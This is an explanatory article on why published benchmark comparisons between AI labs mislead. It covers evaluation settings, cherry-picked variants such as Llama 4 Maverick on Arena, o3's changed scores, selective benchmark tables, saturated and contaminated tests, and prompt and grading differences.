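# How policymakers and the public misread capability comparisons between AI labs

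## What a comparison between two labs' models measures

Companies that develop artificial intelligence, or AI labs, test their models and publish the results beside those of their rivals. An AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, images and other data to answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks on a computer. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word, and developers usually charge by the token. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the price of the company's newest Claude model as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written.

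These tests are called benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens it to a standardized test. Benchmarks have long had effects outside the laboratory. In 1987 a US defence research agency used one to show that the best AI speech-to-text systems did no better than plain statistical methods, and the result helped cause a long slump in funding. Interest returned in 2012, when a neural network beat its competitors by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. Benchmark results now matter much more. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that companies choose which coding tools to buy using the same scores that labs use to promote new models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies,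 found that benchmarks also play a growing role in regulation.

A score is usually the percentage of tasks that the model gets right, as judged by a grader. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the grader is typically a short program that searches the model's output for the letter of the chosen answer. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, the grader is a suite of automatic tests that runs the model's code. When answers are in free text, a second language model often grades them.

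Longer tasks also require a scaffold, or harness, because a model on its own only produces text and cannot open a file or run a program. The scaffold is software that gives the model instructions and a set of tools, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. People in the field call a model working inside a scaffold an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Antigravity are commercial scaffolds for programming.

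### Who publishes comparisons

Developers publish the comparisons that most people see. The announcement of a new model normally includes a vendor table, which compares the model's scores with those of rival models. Many of these scores are self-reported, meaning that each model's own developer measured and published them. For example, Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash states that its figures for other companies' models come from those companies' own reports unless it names another source.

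Several governments have set up institutes that test models, mainly for safety and security, sometimes together with the developers. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organisations would help it test a small Gemini model on confidential benchmarks, under an arrangement that prevents the questions from being used in later training.

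Independent evaluators vary more. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs some benchmarks itself, using the same documented settings for every model, and collects other results from outside sources. The company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into a single index, and a group at Princeton University maintains HAL, a leaderboard for agents. Their independence is a matter of degree. The research organisation METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

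Arena (formerly LMArena and, before that, Chatbot Arena) is a website where visitors type in a request, see answers from two models whose names are hidden, and vote for the better answer. The site uses a large number of these votes to compute a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players from the results of games. Arena has no fixed set of questions and no answer key, so a high score means that people liked a model's answers, which may or may not be correct.

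### A score belongs to a model and a setting

All these publishers print a number next to the name of a model, and it is natural to read the number as a property of the model, like the top speed of a car. It is more accurate to treat it as the output of a procedure into which the model is only one of the inputs:

score = f(model version, questions, prompt, attempts, tools, budget, grader)

f stands for the whole testing process. The prompt is the text that gives the model its task. The tools include the scaffold and the machine it runs on, and the budget is the amount of computing the model may use, usually counted in tokens. Everything in the brackets after the model version makes up the evaluation setting. Changing any one of these inputs can change the score, and there are documented cases for most of them.

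Two models with the same weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, can score differently. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share weights, but R&D World (2026) lists them at 88.0 and 84.3 respectively on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Fable 5 has a safety filter, and when it is triggered, an older model takes over mid-task. A model's score can also change with the version of the questions. Princeton's HAL lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8% on the original airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and at 71.8% on a cleaned-up version.

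When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024, most of the model's reported lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, came from a difference in prompting. Chan showed in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason in steps, while the rivals' figures in the same comparison came from tests without that instruction. GPT-4o scored 88.7% with the instruction and 87.2% under the rivals' method. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, so the lead shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.4 when both models are tested the same way.

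Effects are larger on agent benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold alone makes a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The token limit can matter even on a multiple-choice test. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to work through GPQA-Diamond properly, and some of the companies that host the model cut it off sooner. An answer cut off before its last line counts as wrong, even if the model would have finished it correctly. Scores can also depend on the grading software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that two programs for extracting answers can assign different scores to identical text. The number of attempts matters too, since a model that gets credit for any success in several tries cannot do worse than on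 the first try alone.

Some published scores are close to what outside testers measure. Epoch AI compared four common ways of running GPQA-Diamond, which differed in their prompts and in how much randomness they allowed in the answers. When it varied these choices for gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and the test is short enough that chance could explain the spread. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared the labs' self-reported GPQA scores with its own measurements and found no statistically significant difference for any of the top models it checked. The standard error was 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could have missed a difference of about 4 points but is very unlikely to have missed one of 15. How a test is run seems to matter least on short question-and-answer tests and most on tests where a model has to use tools over many steps, the kind that now dominates launch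 announcements.

### An invented example

Suppose two models, A and B, each attempt the same 200 mathematics problems, with the same prompt and grader throughout. For each model, the only thing that varies is whether it may run short Python programs.

| Model | Attempts | Tools | Token budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none | 20,000 | 62% |
| A | 1 | Python | 20,000 | 71% |
| B | 1 | none | 20,000 | 64% |
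| B | 1 | Python | 20,000 | 69% |

The two rows for model A describe one and the same program, and they lie nine points apart. Now let the developer of B publish a vendor table with its own best result, 69%, next to the figure of 62% that it found for A. The table shows B ahead by seven points. That gap has two parts:

69 − 62 = (69 − 71) + (71 − 62) = −2 + 9 = 7

The first bracket compares the two models with the same tools, and B is behind by two points. The second bracket is the effect of Python on model A, which has nothing to do with B. The developer of A could do the same in reverse, printing 71% against 64% and also announcing a seven-point lead, and every number in both tables would be correct.

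A matched comparison, which tests every model in the same setting, removes the second bracket. The result still holds only for that setting. B leads by two points without Python, and A does with Python.

Real tables show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the announcements of several models released within one week in September 2026. On the AutomationBench benchmark, Anthropic's table gave 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's table gave 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Opus 5's score differed by 23.4 points between the tables. In this case, both tables put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, by 7.3 points in Anthropic's and 3.6 in Meta's. Marie concludes that differences of this size must come at least partly from the version of the benchmark, the scaffold, the tools, the budget or the scoring.

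The ranking of models can change with the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models on τ-bench that varied only the scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-4o tied with Anthropic's Sonnet under one scaffold and finished last under another. The largest shift in a single model's score was 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each combination of model and scaffold was run once on 15 tasks, so that shift amounts to four tasks, and the change in ranking may be partly due to chance.

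Readers often cannot fill in the inputs of f themselves. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored how fully well-known benchmark papers describe their own tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four papers on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66, and eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. Agent benchmarks, where the setting matters most, were therefore less fully documented, though the sample was small and had a single rater.

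### Three questions in one table

Chan observed that people use the numbers in launch announcements to decide which labs are "ahead" and often also to decide which model to use. These are different decisions, and a table of scores invites readers to run together three questions:

- Which model does better under identical conditions?
- Which model reaches the higher score when each works under its own best conditions?
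- Which product serves a user better at a given price?

A matched comparison measures how models perform under identical conditions. For agent benchmarks, this usually means running every model in the same standard scaffold, such as the deliberately simple mini-SWE-agent, which Epoch AI considers sufficient for most comparisons between models.

Some comparisons test each model under its own best conditions, with the scaffold, prompt and budget that suit it. The Coding Agent Index in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) does this. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 inside Google's own Antigravity software, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62 inside Anthropic's Claude Code, with different settings for reasoning time. The three-point difference is between two combinations of model, scaffold and setting. People disagree about whether identical or best conditions make the fairer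 test, mostly because of the computing budgets involved.

Price and speed matter only when the question is about products. In September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the general index in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A task cost $1.99 with Argon and $3.26 with Astra, but Google was selling Argon at half price. At the standard price, the same task would cost $3.98, making Argon the more expensive of the two without changing either score. Waiting time can matter as much as price. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first on the index with a score of 65, but each task costs $26.54 and takes about 44 minutes.

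Which of the invented models A and B is better depends on the question. When both are tested under identical conditions, the leader depends on whether Python is available. When each is tested under its own best conditions, A wins by 71% to 69%. If A with Python costs $0.90 per problem and B with Python costs $0.30, a correct answer costs about $1.27 from A and $0.43 from B, so many users would choose B.

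### The order of the checks

To tell which of these questions a published comparison can answer, a reader first needs to know who ran the tests, which version of each model they tested, and who chose the benchmarks. The reader then needs to compare, in order, the questions, prompts and grading; the number of attempts; the tools, agent software and machines; and the computing power each model could use. If these settings match, or the reader can allow for the differences, the next step is to check whether the gap is larger than the measurement error. Converting the scores into a lead in percent or months makes sense only after these checks.

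## Who ran the tests, on which model, and who chose the benchmarks

An AI lab that publishes a table comparing its model with rivals chooses which version of its own model to test, where to get the rivals' scores, and which benchmarks to include. Each choice can create or hide a gap between two models, even when every score is accurate.

### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, took second place on the voting site Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Particle.news' *Meta Faces Backlash Over Use of Experimental AI Model for Benchmark Testing* gives Maverick's rating as 1417.

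That rating belonged to Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The Maverick that people could download was a different model, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the answers on Arena.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) on 8 April, it wrote that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Arena also changed its leaderboard policy and added the downloadable version to the site. AINews reported that this version finished below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

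Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put the word "experimental" in the name. However, Meta had not said that the result did not apply to the model it was giving away. The rating fairly measured how much voters liked the experimental version, but it was a mistake to read it as a rating of the released one. Readers can often catch this mistake by checking whether the exact model name in a table matches that of the model on offer.

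### Choosing the best of many variants

Meta had tested many more versions than the one that appeared on the Arena leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million Arena votes covering 243 models from 42 developers. By sampling votes between January and March 2025, they found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google. Arena let developers test unreleased models under hidden names, then published results only for those that became publicly available.

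Publishing only the best of several results raises the expected score, even if all the variants are equally good. A measured rating is partly luck, because it depends on which visitors happen to vote and what they ask. The variant with the highest rating is likely to have had good luck. If the measured ratings follow a bell curve, then

expected best score = average score + c(N) × s

where N is the number of variants, s is the standard deviation of their measured ratings (how widely they spread around the average), and c(N) is a multiplier that grows with N.

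| Variants tested (N) | c(N) | Expected gain if s = 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Luck alone produces a spread of about 10 points when each rating has a margin of error of about ±20. A 20-point lead on Arena's scale means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. This small difference in quality can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

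Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena disputed much of this in a public response. It argued that the difference between the two identical copies' scores is ordinary statistical noise because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

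The size of the effect is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from 10. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula, the two sides' estimates imply different spreads, about 27 points for a gain of 50 from 20 variants and about 5 points for a gain of 11 from 50 variants.

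Part of the disagreement is over what counts as inflation. Suppose 27 variants differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds random error with the same standard deviation. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the top variant will score about 28 points above the average. Half of that lead is luck, and the other half is real, because voters do prefer that variant. Arena considers finding the best variant a legitimate use of the site, and points out that the part due to luck shrinks as new votes come in after the release. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

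Even the real half of the gain complicates a comparison between labs, because one lab's best of 27 attempts is being compared with what may be a rival's only one. Arena says that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that its testing policy has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no academic lab that had tested a private model, and concluded that only some developers knew they could. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and Arena was defending its own product, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

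Private testing also gives a developer examples of what Arena's visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The experiment does show that a model can learn the style of a particular test, and the added Arena data helped little on other tasks.

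### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

A model can also change between its announcement and its release. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3. The Decoder reported that it solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. The previous best score was about 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch AI published its own result for the released model, a score of about 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

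OpenAI's figure was not necessarily false. According to BusinessGhana, the company's December chart also included a lower score, which was in line with Epoch AI's result. News coverage had focused on the higher score.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, given the model more computing power, or tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 that Epoch AI used. The different questions alone are unlikely to explain the gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the earlier 180, and the model had also solved the ten public problems that Epoch AI leaves out, it would have scored only 22% on the earlier set.

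ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model itself had also changed. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of visual puzzle benchmarks, had tested both versions of o3 on the first benchmark in the series. The December preview scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with much more. The released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, it returned no answer to seven of the 100 tasks, but answering all seven correctly would have raised its score only to 60%.

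ARC Prize lists several differences between the two versions. OpenAI had told it that the preview's training included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, whereas the released model had no direct training on it. The released model could also read images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and customers could not get the level of computing available to the preview. Anyone who used the December scores to compare OpenAI with its rivals was therefore comparing a system nobody could buy with products already on sale. The comparison could still show what OpenAI was able to build, but it was less informative about what customers would get.

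Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems, and has access to all the questions and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Access to the solutions does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on them, but rival labs had no such access, and outsiders could not check how OpenAI used it. Epoch AI withheld the 50 solutions to make an independent check possible.

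The questions also had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Both original o3 scores therefore come from a version of the test that Epoch AI has since replaced.

### Where the rivals' figures come from

Google copied figures for competing models from the competitors' own reports when it presented results for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Figures copied this way are more likely to show a model at its best, because a company has more reason to spend weeks finding the right prompt for its own model than for a competitor's. But they may be out of date if the competitor has since improved its model.

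Anthropic's launch table for Claude 3 in March 2024 compared it with a year-old version of GPT-4, although OpenAI was by then selling a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. The GPT-4 figures came from OpenAI's technical report on the original model, according to DailyAI's *Anthropic releases Claude 3 which beats GPT-4 in benchmarks* (2024). Claude 3 Opus scored 84.9% on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, against 67% for GPT-4, as Beebom's *Anthropic Announces Claude 3 AI Models; Beats GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra* (2024) reported. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, it led by only 0.4 points, 86.8% against 86.4%.

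Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote, where it wrote that engineers had optimised the prompts and worked examples for a newer GPT-4 Turbo model and reported higher scores. MSPoweruser's *Is Claude 3 really better than GPT-4* (2024) compared those scores with Anthropic's and found GPT-4 Turbo ahead on every test where a direct comparison was possible. This comparison was also flawed, because the prompts for GPT-4 Turbo had been carefully optimised, while Anthropic's prompts for Claude were more ordinary. The article also mistakenly called the optimisation fine-tuning, which means further training of the model, when the engineers had changed only the prompts. Anthropic's table supported the claim that Claude 3 Opus beat the original GPT-4, but it could not show whether Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI's best model. Readers could easily conclude that it had from a headline saying that Claude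 3 beats GPT-4.

Figures for rivals can also change after publication. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared successive versions of the announcement. At 2:23 p.m. OpenAI listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on one benchmark. By 5:17 p.m. the figure was 78%, and the next day it was 83%. The figure for OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 83% to 80.5% and back to 83%. If both sets of figures are from the same benchmark, Anthropic's model was 4.8 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in the first version, 2.5 points behind in the second, and level in the third.

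Astra's own score on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the ARC-AGI series, rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published announcement. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company always verifies its evaluations before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. That explains the change to Astra's score, but not the two changes to Fable 5.1's score, which came after the announcement was public. Many people copy such tables on launch day, and anyone who copied the first version recorded a lead that had disappeared by evening.

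### Which benchmarks appear in the table

Even a table with current and accurate figures for every model covers only the benchmarks its publisher selected. Suppose models A and B take eight tests, and A's score minus B's is +6, +4, +3, +1, −1, −3, −4 and −6 points. The average difference is zero. If A's developer publishes only the four tests A wins, its table shows an average lead of 3.5 points. B's developer can publish the other four and claim the same lead for B.

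Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, measured how much AI developers overlap in the benchmarks they select. They reviewed by hand the announcements of 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 leading developers, seven Western and four Chinese. They recorded every benchmark mentioned, merging different names for the same test, and counted 231. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release.

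These percentages count each benchmark once, however many announcements include it, so they somewhat understate how often tables overlap. AIME 2025, a set of problems from a mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, compared with 24.5% for the tenth most common benchmark and 16% for the fifteenth. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the longer technical documents published alongside a release, so some of the missing scores may exist elsewhere. However, the study counts two developers' use of the same benchmark as overlap even if their settings differ.

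Western and Chinese developers preferred different tests. MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images and text, was the second most popular benchmark among the Western developers but the thirtieth among the Chinese ones. GPQA-Diamond ranked first among the Western developers and eighth among the Chinese ones. Launch announcements therefore provide fewer shared tests for comparing an American lab with a Chinese one than for comparing two American labs.

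Developers also described the same test in different ways. Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements that included LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presented it as a test of coding. Others listed it under headings such as reasoning, so a company can claim a lead in "reasoning" based on programming problems. In 36 cases, a developer reported its own model's results on a benchmark it had fully or partly created, and OpenAI accounted for 10 of these. Such benchmarks can be useful to everyone, but their creators can choose tasks that suit their own models.

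A missing score does not show that a model performed poorly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Param2 and Krutrim-2 report no result on GPQA-Diamond, and explains that they may not have run the test, or may have run it and not published the result.

Some abilities are missing from every developer's table. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed 39 releases by six large labs between October 2025 and October 2026, including their model cards, and found 26 public coding benchmarks. In 24 of them, the task fixes in advance what the program should do, and the grader checks whether the model's code does it. None of the 26 has documented tasks that test whether a model can judge if the requested behaviour is sensible, though such judgement is a large part of a software engineer's work. A lead on all 26 would not show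 which model is better at making that judgement.

Comparison tables can also leave out rivals. Anthropic's Claude 3 table covered only commercially available models, so Google's newly announced Gemini 1.5 Pro appeared in the model card instead. Anthropic stated this rule, and it was defensible, but a reader who saw only the table would not have known how Claude compared with Google's newest model. Charts can also exaggerate a gap by starting the axis above zero. If a bar chart starts at 70%, the bar for a score of 80.9% is more than twice as tall as the bar for 74.9%, though the score is only 8% higher.

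### When a benchmark is too easy to separate the models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its practical maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. A lab that is well behind can then appear to have caught up.

In early 2026, leading models from several labs scored close to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The 74.9% was OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5, calculated without some of the problems. Much of the remaining gap to 100% did not represent real room for improvement.

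OpenAI examined 138 problems that its older o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. Some of the automatic tests required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected code that worked. Because OpenAI had picked problems that models found difficult, the same rate may not apply to the benchmark's other 362 problems. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark.

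If no model could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. If one model failed 21 of the 418 fair problems and another failed 10, they would score 79.4% and 81.6% on the full benchmark. The second model would make fewer than half as many mistakes on the fair problems, but score only 2.2 points higher.

Models did solve some of the faulty problems, but they may have seen the solutions in training. The problems come from public software projects, and their solutions are online, where developers collect training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the top score had risen over the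 previous six months. A small lead on this benchmark could therefore reflect what a model had seen in training.

OpenAI competes with other labs on SWE-bench Verified, so it has an interest in which tests they use, but it also helped create the benchmark and was criticising its own work. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer signs of memorisation. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "flawed", though Epoch AI still runs 484 of its problems. Newer tests can also saturate quickly. Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, so a rival's next model could be far more capable and still score at most 0.01 percentage points higher.

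### Do developers inflate their own scores?

All of these problems can arise without a developer reporting a false number, and there is some evidence that developers usually report their own scores accurately. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own measurements for eight models, each from a different lab. The largest differences were 2.8 points in one direction and 2.7 in the other, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

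| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published its own score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. For the other seven models, the developers' scores average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. A difference that small could be due to chance, and it would matter only when two models are nearly tied.

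This makes large-scale inflation of GPQA-Diamond scores unlikely, at least for the best-known models released up to 2025. But results can diverge more on other benchmarks. For example, the US government's results for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 differ from the developer's own. Epoch AI also checked only the scores developers publish for their own models, not the scores they publish for rivals or their choice of benchmarks. Meta's GPQA-Diamond score for Llama 4 Maverick, which was among those checked, was within the margin of error, but in the same month Maverick's Arena rating came from a model nobody could download.

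## Whether the questions, prompts and grading match

Two developers can report scores on the same benchmark, such as MMLU or SWE-bench Verified, after using different numbers of questions, wording them differently and grading the answers by different rules.

### The set of questions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and reported a score of 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later and reported 74.9%. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), GPT-5's score covers only 477 of the 500 problems, because the other 23 could not run on OpenAI's machines. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) gives its model's score out of all 500 and notes that OpenAI's scores are out of 477.

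GPT-5 solved about 0.749 × 477 = 357.3 problems. (No whole number out of 477 rounds to 74.9%, so the score is presumably an average over several runs.) Its score on the full benchmark depends on the 23 missing problems:

- if GPT-5 failed all 23, it would score 357.3 ÷ 500 = 71.5%
- if GPT-5 solved all 23, it would score 380.3 ÷ 500 = 76.1%

Opus 4.1's 74.5% lies between these bounds, so the published figures do not show which model would solve more of the 500 problems. GPT-5 would have to solve just over 15 of the missing 23, about two thirds, to match Opus 4.1.

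The effect is probably much smaller than the bounds allow. OpenAI dropped the problems for technical reasons that have no obvious connection with how hard the problems are for GPT-5. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems for similar reasons, and calculated that this would change the score of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, from 59.9% to 59.8% on another group's leaderboard. Omissions were also common at the time. Anthropic had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 problems before it fixed the remaining ones for later models. But the gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 was only 0.4 points, so even a small effect could reverse it.

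OpenAI's score tables for developers cover only its own models. It left out the same 23 problems for all of them, so GPT-5's gain over the older o3, from 69.1% to 74.9%, was measured on the same questions. However, OpenAI also calls GPT-5 "state-of-the-art" on coding benchmarks in the announcement, which is a claim about rivals. For Opus 4.1, that claim is based on the 0.4-point difference in reported scores.

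The same announcement notes that OpenAI's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, differ slightly from those in its previous post because it ran the earlier tests on an older version of the exam.

### What the model sees, and how the evaluator reads its answer

Evaluators who use identical questions can still write different prompts around them. A prompt may begin with a few solved examples, which show the model what kind of reply is expected, such as a single letter. A prompt with five examples is called 5-shot, and one with none is called zero-shot. The prompt may also tell the model to reason in steps before it answers. That instruction produced most of GPT-4o's reported lead over Claude 3 Opus. Evaluators also choose how to format the options, for example "A." or "(A)", and whether to name the subject of the question.

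Even GPQA-Diamond has no standard prompt. Only two of the four common prompts that Epoch AI compared ask the model to think step by step. One of OpenAI's testing programs adds a long set of general instructions for certain Claude models but none for reasoning models.

The evaluator must also decide how to get an answer out of the model. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The evaluator can let the model write text, one token at a time, and then look for the answer in that text. Alternatively, the evaluator can compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D without having the model write anything, and take the most probable letter as the answer.

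Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options can give weak models higher scores than making them write an answer. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the example of a model whose most probable next word is "Zygote", which is not one of the options. The model would get no credit if it had to write its answer, but it can still score a point if the evaluator compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters.

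### The 2023 dispute over MMLU

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, wrote that explanation during a public dispute in 2023. Users of its leaderboard had noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower there on MMLU than in Meta's own paper. The company tested several models with three programs that all used the same questions and five solved examples.

| Model | Original program: probability of each letter | Stanford's HELM: letter the model writes | EleutherAI's program: probability of each full answer |
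|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

LLaMA-65B is 7.8 points ahead of Falcon-40B under the original program. It is 3.9 points behind under the program the leaderboard used, which came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The prompts differed by only a few words. Hugging Face did not test the wording and the scoring separately, so its results do not show how much each contributed. But the two programs that asked for a letter gave almost the same scores, even though one compared probabilities and the other read text. EleutherAI later changed its program to match the original.

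Developers kept using their own methods. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) argued that non-standard prompting, including in Google's figures for Gemini Ultra, made MMLU scores hard to compare. The Stanford group published its own results, using the same simple style of prompt throughout, and released every prompt and answer.

### When the scoring does not suit the model

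A scoring method can work well for one model and fail for another. *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing.

The fourth method put each question in a chat template, which uses markers to separthe user's message from the model's reply, and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters at the start of the reply. This works only if the model would begin its reply with a letter, which Qwen3-14B did not reliably do with this template. The model could answer about three quarters of the questions correctly, but the evaluator was checking the wrong position in the reply.

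The full spread for Qwen3-14B was 56 points. A similar comparison on two other models produced gaps of 12.6 points for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so readers can't apply a standard correction to scores from the faulty method. An evaluator would probably notice a score of 21%, but could easily mistake a loss of 12.6 points for a real weakness of the model. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also found that the effect of the text around a question ranged from almost nothing to enough to dominate the average score.

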